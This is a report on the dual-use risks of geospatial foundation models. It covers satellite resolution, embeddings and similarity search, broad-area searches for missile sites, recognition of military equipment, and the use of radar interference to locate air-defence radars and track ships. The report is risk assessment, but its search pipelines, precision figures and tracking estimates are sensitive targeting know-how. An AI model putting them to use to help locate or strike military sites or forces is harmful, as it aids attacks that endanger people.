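# Evaluating geospatial foundation models for dual-use capabilities

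## Satellite images, the models trained on them, and the meaning of dual use

A geospatial foundation model is an AI model that a developer pretrains on a very large archive of satellite images or other geographic data and that others adapt to many kinds of mapping and detection. Conservation groups use such models to follow deforestation, and agricultural researchers use them to map crops. The same abilities can help someone find an air base, follow a ship or trace a power grid. This makes the models dual-use, meaning that they can serve both civilian ends and hostile or military ones. The field has grown fast since Stanford researchers published SatMAE, one of the first such models, in 2022. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) evaluates 89 such models.

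What any of these models can find depends first on the images that go into it.

### Optical and radar images, and how sharp and fresh they are

Optical satellites record sunlight reflected from the ground. Most also record wavelengths outside human vision, such as near infrared, which distinguishes healthy plants from bare soil. They capture little at night and nothing through thick cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out their own microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud. But SAR images look nothing like photographs. Metal and sharp corners appear bright, smooth water appears dark, and people need training to read the result. SAR is also difficult for models, and Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, singles out its physics as especially challenging for anyone who wants one model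 to handle every sensor. The European Union's Sentinel programme provides free images of both kinds, radar from Sentinel-1 and optical from Sentinel-2, and the United States provides free optical images from its Landsat satellites.

Ground sample distance is the width on the ground of one pixel. It can differ between the bands, or ranges of wavelengths, that a single camera records. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) lists four of Sentinel-2's thirteen bands at 10 m, six at 20 m and three at 60 m. In a military search for a vehicle 7 m long and 3.5 m wide, roughly the hull of a battle tank, the target would measure 0.7 by 0.35 pixels in the 10 m bands and less in the others.

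| Ground sample distance | Vehicle of 7 m by 3.5 m, in pixels |
|---|---|
| 30 m | under 3% of one pixel's area |
| 10 m | about a quarter of one pixel's area |
| 3 m | about 2 by 1 |
| 0.6 m | about 12 by 6 |
| 0.3 m | about 23 by 12 |

At 10 m resolution, the vehicle can change a pixel's colour or radar echo, but it has no visible shape. Nothing in the image distinguishes a tank from a lorry or a shed, so no model can tell them apart from that image. At 3 m, the vehicle appears as a smudge. At 0.3 m, the sharpest class of image that companies commonly sell, about 270 pixels show its outline and shadow. Larger objects are visible at much coarser resolutions. For example, a hangar measuring 60 m by 40 m covers 24 pixels at 10 m.

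A sharp satellite image can be out of date. Revisit time is the interval between two usable images of the same place, and cloudy days lengthen it for optical satellites. NASA merges Landsat and Sentinel-2 into one 30 m archive that offers a new image every two to three days on average. Sharp images of the whole world are updated far less often. *Very high resolution canopy height maps from RGB imagery* (2023) used a global mosaic at about 0.5 m from the American company Maxar, with a refresh interval of under 36 months for most of the area. A customer can order a recent sharp image of one place, but has to know which place to order. This is much of the reason that free, coarse imagery with wide coverage is useful for searches.

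Latency is the delay between when a satellite takes an image and when a user receives the image or a result drawn from it. It matters more for locating things that move than for locating fixed structures such as bridges. A lorry that drives off at 50 km/h just after the satellite passes may be anywhere within 50 km after one hour, and within 300 km after six.

### How a model learns from images that nobody has labelled

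Before foundation models, a team that wanted to map brick kilns had to mark thousands of kilns by hand and train a model that could only do that. Labeling was the main constraint, and pretraining gets around it by using a training task made from the images themselves.

Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, describe a clear case, a model by IBM and NASA. Each training sample is a set of four images of the same place, taken one to six months apart. The software cuts them into small patches and hides some at random. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers. A second part, the decoder, uses those lists to predict the pixels of the hidden patches. The training error is the average squared difference between predicted and true pixels,

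error = (1/n) · Σ (true pixel − predicted pixel)²,

where the sum runs over the n hidden pixels, and the software adjusts the network's parameters to shrink it. After 400 passes through 4.2 million samples, the network predicts well only if it has picked up regularities such as the course of a road or the seasonal greening of a field. The developers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder, also called the backbone.

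Random hiding is rather too easy for satellite data, because a patch looks so much like its neighbours and like itself a month earlier. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *OlmoEarth*, therefore hide whole groups of bands, so that their model must, for example, work out the radar picture from the optical one. They also make it predict existing maps, including OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world. They drew 285,288 locations from 120 categories of map feature, from roads to geothermal power plants. Szwarcman and colleagues likewise oversampled cities. Neither team had military uses in mind, but training on built-up and industrial places presumably makes models better at interpreting them.

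Opinions differ on how much of a barrier the cost of pretraining is. Cazares, who works at Google Public Sector, calls it immense and says it concentrates development in large industrial laboratories. The larger Prithvi model needed about 58,000 hours of processor time on 240 graphics chips. But costs at the low end have fallen sharply. *OlmoEarth v1.3*, an October 2026 announcement from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that renting chips for the final training run of its current model cost about $2,720, down from $15,060 for the first version a year earlier. That figure excludes staff, data preparation and failed experiments. Even so, a modest company or any state could afford to repeat the run, and Ai2 has published the data and code for doing so.

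The lists of numbers that come out of the encoder are embeddings. Carini and Morrissey (2026), in *A Primer for Earth Data Embeddings*, stress a distinction that newcomers often miss: a developer trains the model once, at high cost, and anyone who has it can afterwards run it over new images to produce embeddings, with no further learning. Similar places get similar lists, and arithmetic can measure how similar. In the dataset that Google publishes from its AlphaEarth Foundations model, each 10 m pixel has 64 numbers for each calendar year, scaled so that the list has length 1. To compare two lists a and b, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up:

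similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄.

The result is the cosine of the angle between a and b, which is 1 when the two lists are identical and falls as they diverge. If a and b describe two places, a high value means the places are similar, so a user can pick one known example and rank every pixel in a country by its similarity to that example. If they describe one place in two years, a low value means something changed.

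A shift in embeddings can show that a place changed without showing what changed. Ai2 mapped these shifts around La Pampa, a gold-mining area in the Peruvian Amazon. Between 2017 and 2020, the largest shifts followed the mines as they spread southeast. Between 2020 and 2025, the largest shifts were in an older mining zone to the west, caused partly by new digging and partly by forest growing back. These opposite changes gave the same signal, and someone had to look at the images to tell them apart.

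To get a labelled map, a user has to adapt the model. Cazares sorts the methods by effort. The lightest uses the embeddings as they are, to measure similarity or detect change. The next trains a small classifier that a user corrects with a handful of examples. A heavier method trains a new output layer, or head, on top of a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the backbone, which usually gives the best accuracy but needs the most computation. In *AlphaEarth Foundations*, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) tested simple classifiers on their embeddings with few labels. With up to 300 labelled points per class, the classifiers had about 24% less error on average than the next-best method. The advantage was about 10% with ten points per class and about 4% with one. Labels still matter, but work that once took many thousands of them now takes hundreds.

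Cazares presents this arrangement as a separation of duties that benefits confidentiality, because the company that pretrains the model never needs the user's labels or learns the user's purpose. This is an advantage for a ministry with sensitive data, but it also means a developer who publishes a model cannot tell whether the people who fine-tune it are labelling maize or missile launchers.

### Three families of model

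The most useful way to group the 89 models for judging misuse is by what a user must put in and what comes out. The table lists the main examples, starting with models for free imagery, followed by a backbone for sharp imagery and then models that also accept text.

| Model | Takes in | Gives out | Parameters | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth Foundations (Google DeepMind) | optical, radar, laser and climate data | yearly embeddings at 10 m | about 480 million | over 10.1 million image sequences | Brown and colleagues; Google |
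| OlmoEarth, first version (Ai2) | up to a year of Sentinel and Landsat images | embeddings; maps after fine-tuning | 1.4 million to 300 million | 285,288 places at 10 m | Herzog and colleagues |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 (IBM, NASA) | series of 30 m images | embeddings; maps after fine-tuning | 300 or 600 million | 4.2 million samples | Szwarcman and colleagues |
| DINOv3, satellite version (Meta) | single colour images | embeddings; detections after training a head | 7 billion, plus a smaller copy | 493 million images at 0.6 m | described below |
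| Remote Sensing Foundations (Google) | images at 0.1 to 10 m, and text | objects that match a text query | 300 or 400 million | high-resolution aerial images and text | Cazares |

Models for free imagery are suited to things the size of a field, a mine or a runway. Their main attraction is convenience. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) reports more than 1.4 trillion embeddings per year. At 64 bytes each, a year of embeddings for the planet's land takes up roughly 90 terabytes. Ai2 offers its own global set of embeddings through a web page that requires no account. ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) describes a similar model, Tessera, which also builds yearly embeddings from the two Sentinels.

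How a developer releases such a model changes what a user can do with it. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) notes that Google released AlphaEarth's embeddings but not the model. A user therefore has one embedding per place per calendar year and cannot make one from last week's image. OlmoEarth and Prithvi were released as models, so a user can run them on new images as they arrive.

The satellite version of DINOv3 was trained on much sharper images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, pretrained it on Maxar images, each about 300 m across, in which the example vehicle covers 12 by 6 pixels. The model does not come with images, so users have to buy or otherwise obtain them. Meta also published the ordinary DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion images from the web. The satellite version was better at estimating tree height, but the web version was better at finding objects in overhead images, scoring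 80.5 against 76.6 on the public DIOR test. A general vision model with no special training on satellite images can thus be the stronger tool for detection, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control "satellite models" as a class.

Users also apply models to images from sensors that the developer did not have in mind. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) applies the satellite DINOv3 to Sentinel-2 images by keeping three of the thirteen bands. The model runs on these images, but a vehicle in them is still only a quarter of a pixel in size.

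Vision-language models take images and text together. Their developers train them on captioned images, pulling the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A user can then type "golf course" and get boxes around golf courses without labelling any. Finer distinctions are harder, such as telling a small yacht from a fishing boat, for which Cazares says the user needs to provide a few corrected examples. Telling one type of armoured vehicle from another is presumably at least as hard.

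In the newest arrangement, a large language model directs the other models as an agent that plans a task and calls mapping tools to carry it out. In Cazares's example, a disaster manager asks which neighbourhoods a hurricane damaged most. The agent works out the affected region from weather data, fetches recent images from an archive, uses a vision-language model to mark every building, gives each building a damage score and ranks the districts. The individual steps are not new, but the agent lets the manager get the ranking without training in any of them.

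### Dual use, open-source intelligence and uplift

The same steps used to assess damage from the hurricane can be used to assess bomb damage after an air raid, with almost no change to the software. This is a clear case of dual use, but the label does little to settle whether a technology should be restricted. Road maps and weather forecasts are also dual-use, and few people want to restrict them.

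Much of the relevant work is already done through open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on material anyone can obtain, such as commercial imagery, maps, photographs and the position signals that ships broadcast. Journalists, human-rights investigators and armies all practise it. Skilled people with ordinary tools can already find a good deal without a geospatial model.

Hence the need for a comparison. Uplift is how much better a given actor does with the model than with the best alternative it could otherwise use:

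uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative.

In a hypothetical case, a small group needs 40 days to search images of a province by eye, 10 days with a model that anyone can already download, and 8 days with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2 days rather than 32, because the group could already use the existing model. For a state with its own satellites and hundreds of analysts, the uplift may be zero, so an uplift figure is meaningful only for a specified actor and task.

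A weakness of this definition is that if every developer compares its model with those already published, each release looks nearly harmless, even though the group has gone from 40 days to 8. The narrow comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding about one release, but a government assessing how the whole field has affected the safety of its bases needs the wide one.

### From search to strike

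Armed forces describe an attack as a chain of steps. The US Air Force's steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Four steps are enough for this report.

Targeting begins with a search, which reduces a large area to a list of places worth a closer look. Models help most at this stage because the work is repetitive and a person can check the results. Someone must then identify what is at each place, which for a vehicle takes sharp images and either a good detector or a trained analyst. If the target can move, the attacker must also track it, which depends far more on how often satellites revisit the area and how quickly their images arrive than on the quality of a model. Finally, the decision to strike requires a commander willing to give the order, some judgement about civilians nearby, and a weapon that can reach the place before the information is out of date.

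Cazares makes the same point about peaceful work, calling a geospatial model one component of a "human-driven operational system". In the hurricane example, people have to define the problem, label images, adapt the model and keep it running. For critical uses, Cazares also wants interlocks, which block any action on a model's output until a person has confirmed it. A careful agency would install interlocks, but an attacker could leave them out.

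A rough calculation shows how much the other links matter. Treat each link as having its own chance of success, given that the earlier ones held, and multiply:

P(strike) = P(search) × P(identification) × P(tracking) × P(engagement).

Suppose a model doubles the chance of a successful search from 0.4 to 0.8, while the chance of success is 0.9 for identification and 0.8 for engagement. For a mobile launcher that the attacker can track only one time in twenty, the overall chance of a successful attack rises from about 1.4% to 2.9%. For a fuel depot, which needs no tracking, it rises from 29% to 58%. These figures are invented, and the steps are less independent in practice, but the gap between the two cases would remain under most other assumptions. An armed group with long-range drones and few image analysts could therefore gain a good deal against fixed sites, but it would first need fresher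 images to target forces that move every few hours.

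## Finding military sites and equipment across large areas

Broad-area search means searching a large region for places of military interest. Analysts have done this by eye for decades, first with aerial photographs and later with satellite images. The work is slow because nearly all the land they look at holds nothing of interest. Even before foundation models existed, software could check the empty land for them. Foundation models have mainly shortened the preparation. They need fewer labelled examples, so analysts can switch sooner from one kind of target to another.

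### From a region to a short list

The software first cuts the images of a region into tiles. Each tile has to be large enough to hold the whole target, and neighbouring tiles usually overlap so that a site cut by the edge of one appears whole in another. A model then scores each tile. A detector trained on labelled examples of the target scores a tile by how likely it is to contain one, while similarity search scores it by how closely its embedding matches that of a known example. The searcher chooses a threshold, and a person checks the tiles that score above it to decide what each one shows.

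Recall is the share of real targets that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of empty tiles that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged tiles that really hold a target. It depends on how rare the targets are as well as on the model, and military sites are very rare. Take a hypothetical region of 100,000 tiles, of which 50 hold a site, and a model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

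real sites flagged = 0.90 × 50 = 45

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000

precision = 45 / (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4%

The model greatly reduces review time, even though about 22 of every 23 alarms are false. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each tile can check the 1,045 flagged tiles in about 9 hours, whereas checking all 100,000 would take 833 hours. However, the reviewer never sees the other five sites, because the model did not flag them.

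| | Tiles to review | Real sites among them | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 833 hours |
| 1% false positive rate | 1,045 | 45 | 4% | 8.7 hours |
| 0.1% false positive rate | 145 | 45 | 31% | 1.2 hours |

The model with the higher false positive rate already saves 824 hours. Cutting that rate to 0.1% greatly improves precision but saves only another 7.5 hours. A developer who judged a model harmless because of its low precision could therefore be badly mistaken.

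Searchers usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which also makes them miss some real sites. How much those misses matter depends on the purpose of the search. A commander who wants to fly aircraft through a region needs to know about every missile battery in it, but an armed group looking for a target may need only one. Human review is harder to do without. If someone sent a drone to each of the 1,045 flagged places without checking them first, about 1,000 of the drones would hit the wrong target.

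### A measured search for missile sites

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri measured how much time software saved human searchers. Their study area covered about 88,640 km² of south-eastern China, a little less than the area of Portugal. They trained a convolutional network, the standard kind of image classifier at the time, on only 94 images of missile sites, all from other parts of China. They made about 9,500 variants of each image by shifting, flipping and rotating it. The network also started from parameters learned on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, an early form of the pretraining that foundation models rely on.

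The network scored 19.7 million overlapping squares of land, each 256 m across, in about 13 hours. It flagged 9,278 of them at a 99% confidence threshold. It usually flagged several neighbouring squares for each site, so the software merged neighbours into clusters, which left 2,079 candidates for people to check. The team knew of 16 real sites in the area, and 15 were on the list. Fewer than 1% of the candidates were real, far below the 4% in the hypothetical region, but the list still saved almost all of the labour.

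| Searchers | Method | Average time | Sites found | Precision of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with about 700 hours' experience each | by eye | 57 hours | 85% | 95% |
| Four novices | model's list | 42 minutes | 86% | 95% |
| Two experienced people | model's list | 43 minutes | 94% | 100% |

The novices had never analysed satellite imagery, and they spent little more than a second on each candidate. Their average F1 score was about 90%, as was that of the students who searched unaided. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Individual results varied widely, and one novice found only 11 of the 16 sites.

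These times include only human attention, not the 13 hours of machine time, the roughly 23 hours needed to prepare the training data and train the network, or the work of collecting labels. There may also be more than 16 sites, because the team took 14 from a public compilation and added two that its own searchers found.

The network detected the one site missing from the list with 99.999% confidence, but no neighbouring square crossed the threshold, and the clustering software discarded isolated detections.

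The study also shows that a false positive rate measured on a test set can differ greatly from the rate on real terrain. On test images, the network wrongly flagged 1.6% of empty squares at the chosen threshold. At that rate, it would have raised about 315,000 alarms across the study area, but it flagged only 0.05% of the squares there. Marcum and colleagues had taken their empty test images 5 km from missile sites, and such places presumably look more like missile sites than average terrain does. With other test images, the measured rate could just as easily be too low, so finding out how many false alarms a search will produce requires running it over whole regions.

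Missile sites suit this method because they are large, up to 250 m across in this study. Searching for 7 m vehicles with proportionally smaller windows would take about 1,300 times as many. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) raises this objection to using the Missouri approach for small objects. Later detectors avoid this problem by marking many objects in a larger image at once. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues combined the two scales by using networks to detect the component objects of a missile site, then fusing nearby detections to find the whole site.

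### How much pretraining adds

Because 94 examples were enough in 2017, it is unclear what a foundation model adds. The most striking figures come from mangrove mapping. In Geo Week News' *Ai2's OlmoEarth Platform Aims to Improve Environmental Monitoring* (2025), the OlmoEarth programme manager, Andrew Howe, says that Global Mangrove Watch, a conservation project, used about 5.8 million labelled samples to make its map. Ai2 fine-tuned OlmoEarth on 10,000 samples and produced a better map. Herzog and colleagues put the F1 scores at 98.1% for OlmoEarth and 95.3% for the earlier map, which came from a random forest, an older and simpler kind of model.

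Pretraining probably explains only part of the improvement on mangroves. Herzog and colleagues also trained the same network from random starting parameters, without pretraining. It reached 96.3% accuracy on mangroves, against 97.6% with pretraining, so most of the improvement may have come from using a modern network. On a land-cover task in southern Kenya, the network scored 62.5% without pretraining and 87.0% with it. The mangrove result shows that OlmoEarth performs well, but it is a poor measure of the value of pretraining, which matters much more on harder tasks.

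Label efficiency helps a military searcher more with some targets than with others. Marcum and colleagues confirmed 2,570 missile sites around the world by checking a public compilation, so there are plenty of examples for training a detector to find them. A new kind of site may have only one known example. A conventional detector can learn very little from one example, and fine-tuning does not work much better.

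### Searching from a single click

*Lens* (Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this situation, developed at the satellite company Pixxel. A user clicks on one object on a map, and the tool highlights everything in the region that resembles it, without training or labels. It uses a small version of DINOv3, Meta's general vision model, exactly as released.

The obvious method is to embed every patch of the map and compare each embedding with the clicked one. It works badly, for two reasons. DINOv3's embeddings partly encode where a patch lies within its tile, so two patches in the top left corners of different tiles look alike whatever they show. The developers measured this effect by feeding the model a blank image, in which any difference between patches must come from position, and subtracted it from every embedding. The other trouble is that in a desert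 nearly everything is sand, so all the embeddings are close together and a threshold can hardly separate them. The tool therefore subtracts the average embedding of the region, μ, from each corrected embedding x, and rescales the result to length 1:

z = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖

Two patches now score as similar if they differ from their surroundings in the same way. In one test query, this widened the gap between the median score of target patches and that of other patches from 0.10 to 0.19.

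The tool indexed 1.3 million patches, covering an area larger than Belgium, in 169 seconds on one processor thread, and then returned results 6 to 10 milliseconds after each click. Its accuracy varied widely across eight types of land cover, with F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.80 and a mean of 0.39. These scores somewhat overstate the accuracy a user could expect, because Akbari Asanjan and colleagues used the correct labels to pick the best threshold for each type, and a real user would have to guess it.

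With free 10 m images, each patch is 160 m across, so one of the missile sites from the Missouri study would span only a patch or two. Sharper images would help, but at 0.6 m the same region would need about 280 times as many patches. A single click also leaves it unclear what the user wants to find, so someone who clicks on a ring of launch pads in a desert might get other rings or other patches of similar desert. A trained detector avoids this because its labels include desert with no launch pads.

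Akbari Asanjan and colleagues considered searching AlphaEarth's ready-made embeddings instead, but decided against it. Each embedding summarises how one 10 m pixel changed over a year, whereas a circular field is an arrangement of many pixels. A missile site is too, so the embeddings that are easiest to obtain may not be the most useful for finding one.

Google's *Earth AI* (2025) describes a method that falls between training a detector and searching with a click. The user types the name of an object, and a detector that accepts any text finds candidates. The software selects a few of these for the user to mark as right or wrong, a technique called active learning, and a small classifier learns from the answers which candidates to keep. The user can correct a vague query in minutes, provided the first detector finds the object at all.

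### The Chinese missile silos

One of the best-known open-source discoveries from satellite imagery did not involve a geospatial foundation model. In the summer of 2021, Decker Eveleth, a former fellow and incoming student at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found about 120 silos for intercontinental missiles under construction near Yumen in north-western China. *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, reports that Eveleth and the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis spotted them after studying commercial photographs for weeks.

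In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) describe how they found a field of missile silos under construction at Yumen. Large shelters covered the holes, but they recognized the type of shelter from a Chinese training area, where parts of a silo had been visible outside. The shelters at Yumen stood about 3 km apart across some 1,800 km² of desert. The American company Planet photographed the whole area almost daily at 3 m resolution, just sharp enough to show a shelter. A typical sharper image covers about 78 km², so covering the field would have taken at least 23, and nobody had a reason to order them. Lewis and Eveleth say they could not have found the field without frequent, wide-area images, and they requested sharper ones after finding it.

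*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) records that the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field, with 110 silos, on 26 July, and that a US Air Force research institute announced a third, with at least 29, on 12 August. Three separate groups had announced three fields in about six weeks.

The analysts who found the Yumen site in effect did a similarity search by eye, starting from one known example. A model would probably have done this well, since regular rows of new structures stand out against unchanged desert. It could have saved them weeks of searching, though people would still have had to work out what the shelters were for. The way the model was released would also have mattered, because most of the building began after February 2021. AlphaEarth's yearly embeddings would have shown it only after the site had been reported, while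 a model that users could run on new images might have shown it sooner.

### Military radars in free radar images

Satellite data can reveal some military equipment that is not itself visible. Several air-defence radars transmit in the same frequency band as the European radar satellite Sentinel-1, and their signals are strong enough to overwhelm its radar echoes and leave a bright stripe across the image. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* recounts how the Israeli analyst Harel Dan came across such interference by accident in 2018 and worked out that some of it came from the radars of American-made Patriot missile batteries. Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker* describes a public web map of the interference that the investigative group later built.

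The method needs no AI, but it has considerable weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some known Patriot sites leave no mark. A battery with its radar switched off also leaves none. Mönch, a defence publisher, quotes Dan's own caution that any strong transmitter in the band may cause a mark, and adds that some satellite communications systems use that band. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* notes that such interference is common over war zones, where many ground radars are active.

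*We tracked secret Russian missile launchers in Ukraine using public satellite data*, published in The Conversation, describes a test of the method on Russian S-300 air-defence systems in occupied Ukraine. It reports that the interference places a radar somewhere along a line, not at a point. The researchers also started from locations that social media posts had already confirmed, so the test shows that a known radar can leave a trace. Finding an unknown one is much harder. The stripes of interference can still help analysts decide where to look more closely. They come from a scientific satellite whose operator never intended to expose radars, so an assessment that covers only the model would miss what its input data can reveal.

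### Recognising the equipment itself

Once a search has produced a list of locations, someone has to identify what is at each one. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether vision-language models can do this. The team, half of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected 10,738 images of military scenes from 24 countries and asked 43 models questions about them. Most questions offered four answers, so guessing would get about a quarter of those right.

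| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Choose the detailed type of site | 88% |
| Choose the broad type, such as port, airport or launch site | 82% |
| Infer what a facility is used for | 67% |
| Count objects | 64% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 50% |

The models were thus fairly good at identifying types of places but much worse at locating objects within them. On the last task, the second-best model scored 26% and most scored close to zero. *Semantic-Aware Ship Detection with Vision-Language Integration* (2025) describes the same weakness in language models for satellite images, which analyze whole scenes but do not locate particular targets such as ships.

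Some of those zeros are suspicious, though. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average across all tasks, 71%, but scored exactly 0% at drawing boxes. A model with that average should have hit a few objects by luck, so it may have given its coordinates in a format that the scoring software did not expect. GPT-5.4 scored highest at drawing boxes, but it also wrote the descriptions from which Lai and colleagues built that task, which may have helped it. The team tested every model without fine-tuning, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

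The test also differs from a real search because every image shows a military scene, whereas nearly all of a searcher's tiles show farmland, forest or suburbs. Lai and colleagues did include questions about absent facilities among those about present ones, and the best model answered 99.35% of them all correctly. If the errors were all false alarms and the same rate held for empty land, a search of 100,000 tiles would still produce about 650 false alarms.

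Specialised detectors are the main alternative, and the labelled data for training them is already public. Lai and colleagues list a set of 3,842 images of military aircraft and another of 3,000 images of military vehicles. According to *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026), the aircraft set distinguishes individual types, such as the C-17 transport and the Su-24 fighter-bomber. The vehicle set has only five categories, including civilian vehicles and armoured fighting vehicles, and does not separate one type of tank from another. This difference is unsurprising, since aircraft are large, have distinctive outlines and often stand in the open on plain concrete.

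Ships are big enough to find in free Sentinel-2 images. After fine-tuning, the base version of OlmoEarth detected them with an F1 of 79% and classified their type correctly 75% of the time. The satellite version of DINOv3, which Meta trained on much sharper images, scored only 58% and 55% under the same procedure. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor predictor of what it can find in a particular kind of image.

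*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available detectors on new military footage from the air and the ground, including small and partly hidden objects. So that models trained on civilian data can be compared, it merges tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one class called "vehicle". A high score on such a test would show that a model can find vehicles, but an attacker would still need some way to tell tanks from civilian vehicles.

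### New regions, camouflage and decoys

Detectors often perform worse in regions unlike those they were trained on. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute this to differences in roads, buildings, vehicle types, lighting and image sharpness. They used an image-generating model to adapt a detector to a new region, which raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone. The adapted detector also outscored detectors that accept any text query by more than 50%. A capable team can therefore reduce the loss in performance from a change of region, so a test that runs a model in a new region without adapting it will underestimate what such a team could do.

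The Missouri study also suggests that a small set of local labels can be worth more than a large global one. Its network for China scored 98.2% accuracy with 94 examples, while a network trained on 2,209 sites from around the world scored about 96.5%. The scores are not directly comparable, because each network was tested on images from its own collection and Chinese sites look more alike.

Snow is a less studied problem. In the Missouri tests, removing all colour from the images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, which suggests that the network relied on the shapes of pads and roads. A change in ground colour alone might do little harm, but snow deep enough to cover the pads and roads would hide those shapes. Radar images and repeated passes might get around this, but they would take more work.

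Camouflage can now target detection software as well as the human eye. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites studies in which patterns on vehicles or clothing significantly reduced detector performance. Many of those patterns are garish, and the paper proposes new ones closer to ordinary military camouflage. But it mainly deals with drones and other sensors much closer to the target than a satellite is. At 0.3 m resolution, any blotch smaller than a pixel blends into its neighbours, so a pattern that works against a drone at 50 m could be invisible from orbit. A plain net or a shed would be a safer way to hide a vehicle from satellites.

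Decoys are a harder problem for the searcher, because even a perfect detector would flag them. According to *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), armies have long built mock airbases and dummy tanks to deceive aerial reconnaissance, and someone could also slip synthetic images into an opponent's satellite imagery. The Chinese silos may be a case of large-scale deception. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to hit. China studied that scheme but instead dug shallow holes that looked like silos. Lewis thinks it likely that China built more silos at Yumen than it has missiles to fill, while Eveleth is neutral. When the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* published sharper images of the fields later in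 2021, the Chinese government had still not officially confirmed or denied what they were. The images showed the construction in great detail, but a picture of a closed silo cannot show whether there is a missile inside.

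## Tracking ships, aircraft and vehicles over time

A satellite in low orbit passes over a place within minutes and may not photograph it again for days. Each pass yields at most a detection, which records a ship's size, its location and the time. Tracking the ship requires working out which detection in each later image is the same ship.

Small errors add up quickly. If every link between two images has the same chance p of being right, and the links are independent, the chance that a track of n links is right from end to end is

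P(track) = pⁿ.

Following a ship for a day with hourly images requires matching it from one image to the next 24 times. If each match has a 90% chance of being correct, the whole track is right 8% of the time, compared with 79% if each match has a 99% chance.

Continuous observation would avoid the problem, but few satellites can provide it. *Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot, take images too coarse to identify a ship, while sharper video satellites film for only 90 to 180 seconds at a time. Longer tracks therefore depend on low-orbit satellites, which leave gaps between passes.

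### How far a target can travel between images

A target moving at speed v for time t can be anywhere within a distance v × t of its last known position, so the area to search is

area = π · (v · t)².

Doubling the delay quadruples the circle's area. The table gives the figures for a ship at 20 knots (37 km/h). The last column estimates how many other ships would be inside the circle, assuming about 1.2 vessels per 1,000 km². That density is calculated from a count by Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024). *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* reports about 63,300 vessels detected at any given moment across some 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts.

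| Delay | Radius | Area to search | Other ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 km | 120 km² | usually none |
| 1 hour | 37 km | 4,300 km² | about 5 |
| 6 hours | 222 km | 155,000 km² | about 190 |
| 24 hours | 890 km | 2.5 million km² | about 3,000 |

How long a ship can go unobserved before tracking fails depends on how much area the next image covers and how much detail it shows. A ship at 20 knots can leave a typical 78 km² high-resolution image centred on its last position in about seven minutes. A Sentinel-1 radar image is about 250 km wide, so it would still contain the ship three hours later, but it is too coarse to distinguish that ship from others. After a day, the ship could be anywhere in a circle as large as the Mediterranean, which would take about 32,000 high-resolution images to cover.

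Merchant ships rarely move at random, which makes them easier to track. After a day, a ship that stays within 10 degrees of its course and between 18 and 20 knots would be somewhere in a strip of about 26,000 km², along with about 30 other ships. But a captain who expects pursuit can change course as soon as the satellite has passed.

Sometimes one image is enough to estimate the course and speed of a ship or aircraft. Many satellites record their colour bands a fraction of a second apart, so a moving object appears in a slightly different place in each band. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) uses this lag to measure apparent speed. With a lag of half a second, a ship at 20 knots would shift by about 5 m and an airliner by about 125 m.

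An airliner at 900 km/h travels as far in one hour as the ship does in a day, so analysts can rarely follow an aircraft in flight using satellite images. The images are much better for counting aircraft parked at a base. Lorries are slower and mostly keep to roads, but they drive in dense traffic and many look identical from above. Radar images also show moving objects in the wrong place. Paolo and colleagues found that a vehicle travelling faster than 100 km/h can appear more than a kilometre from its road, sometimes in the sea, where it looks like a boat.

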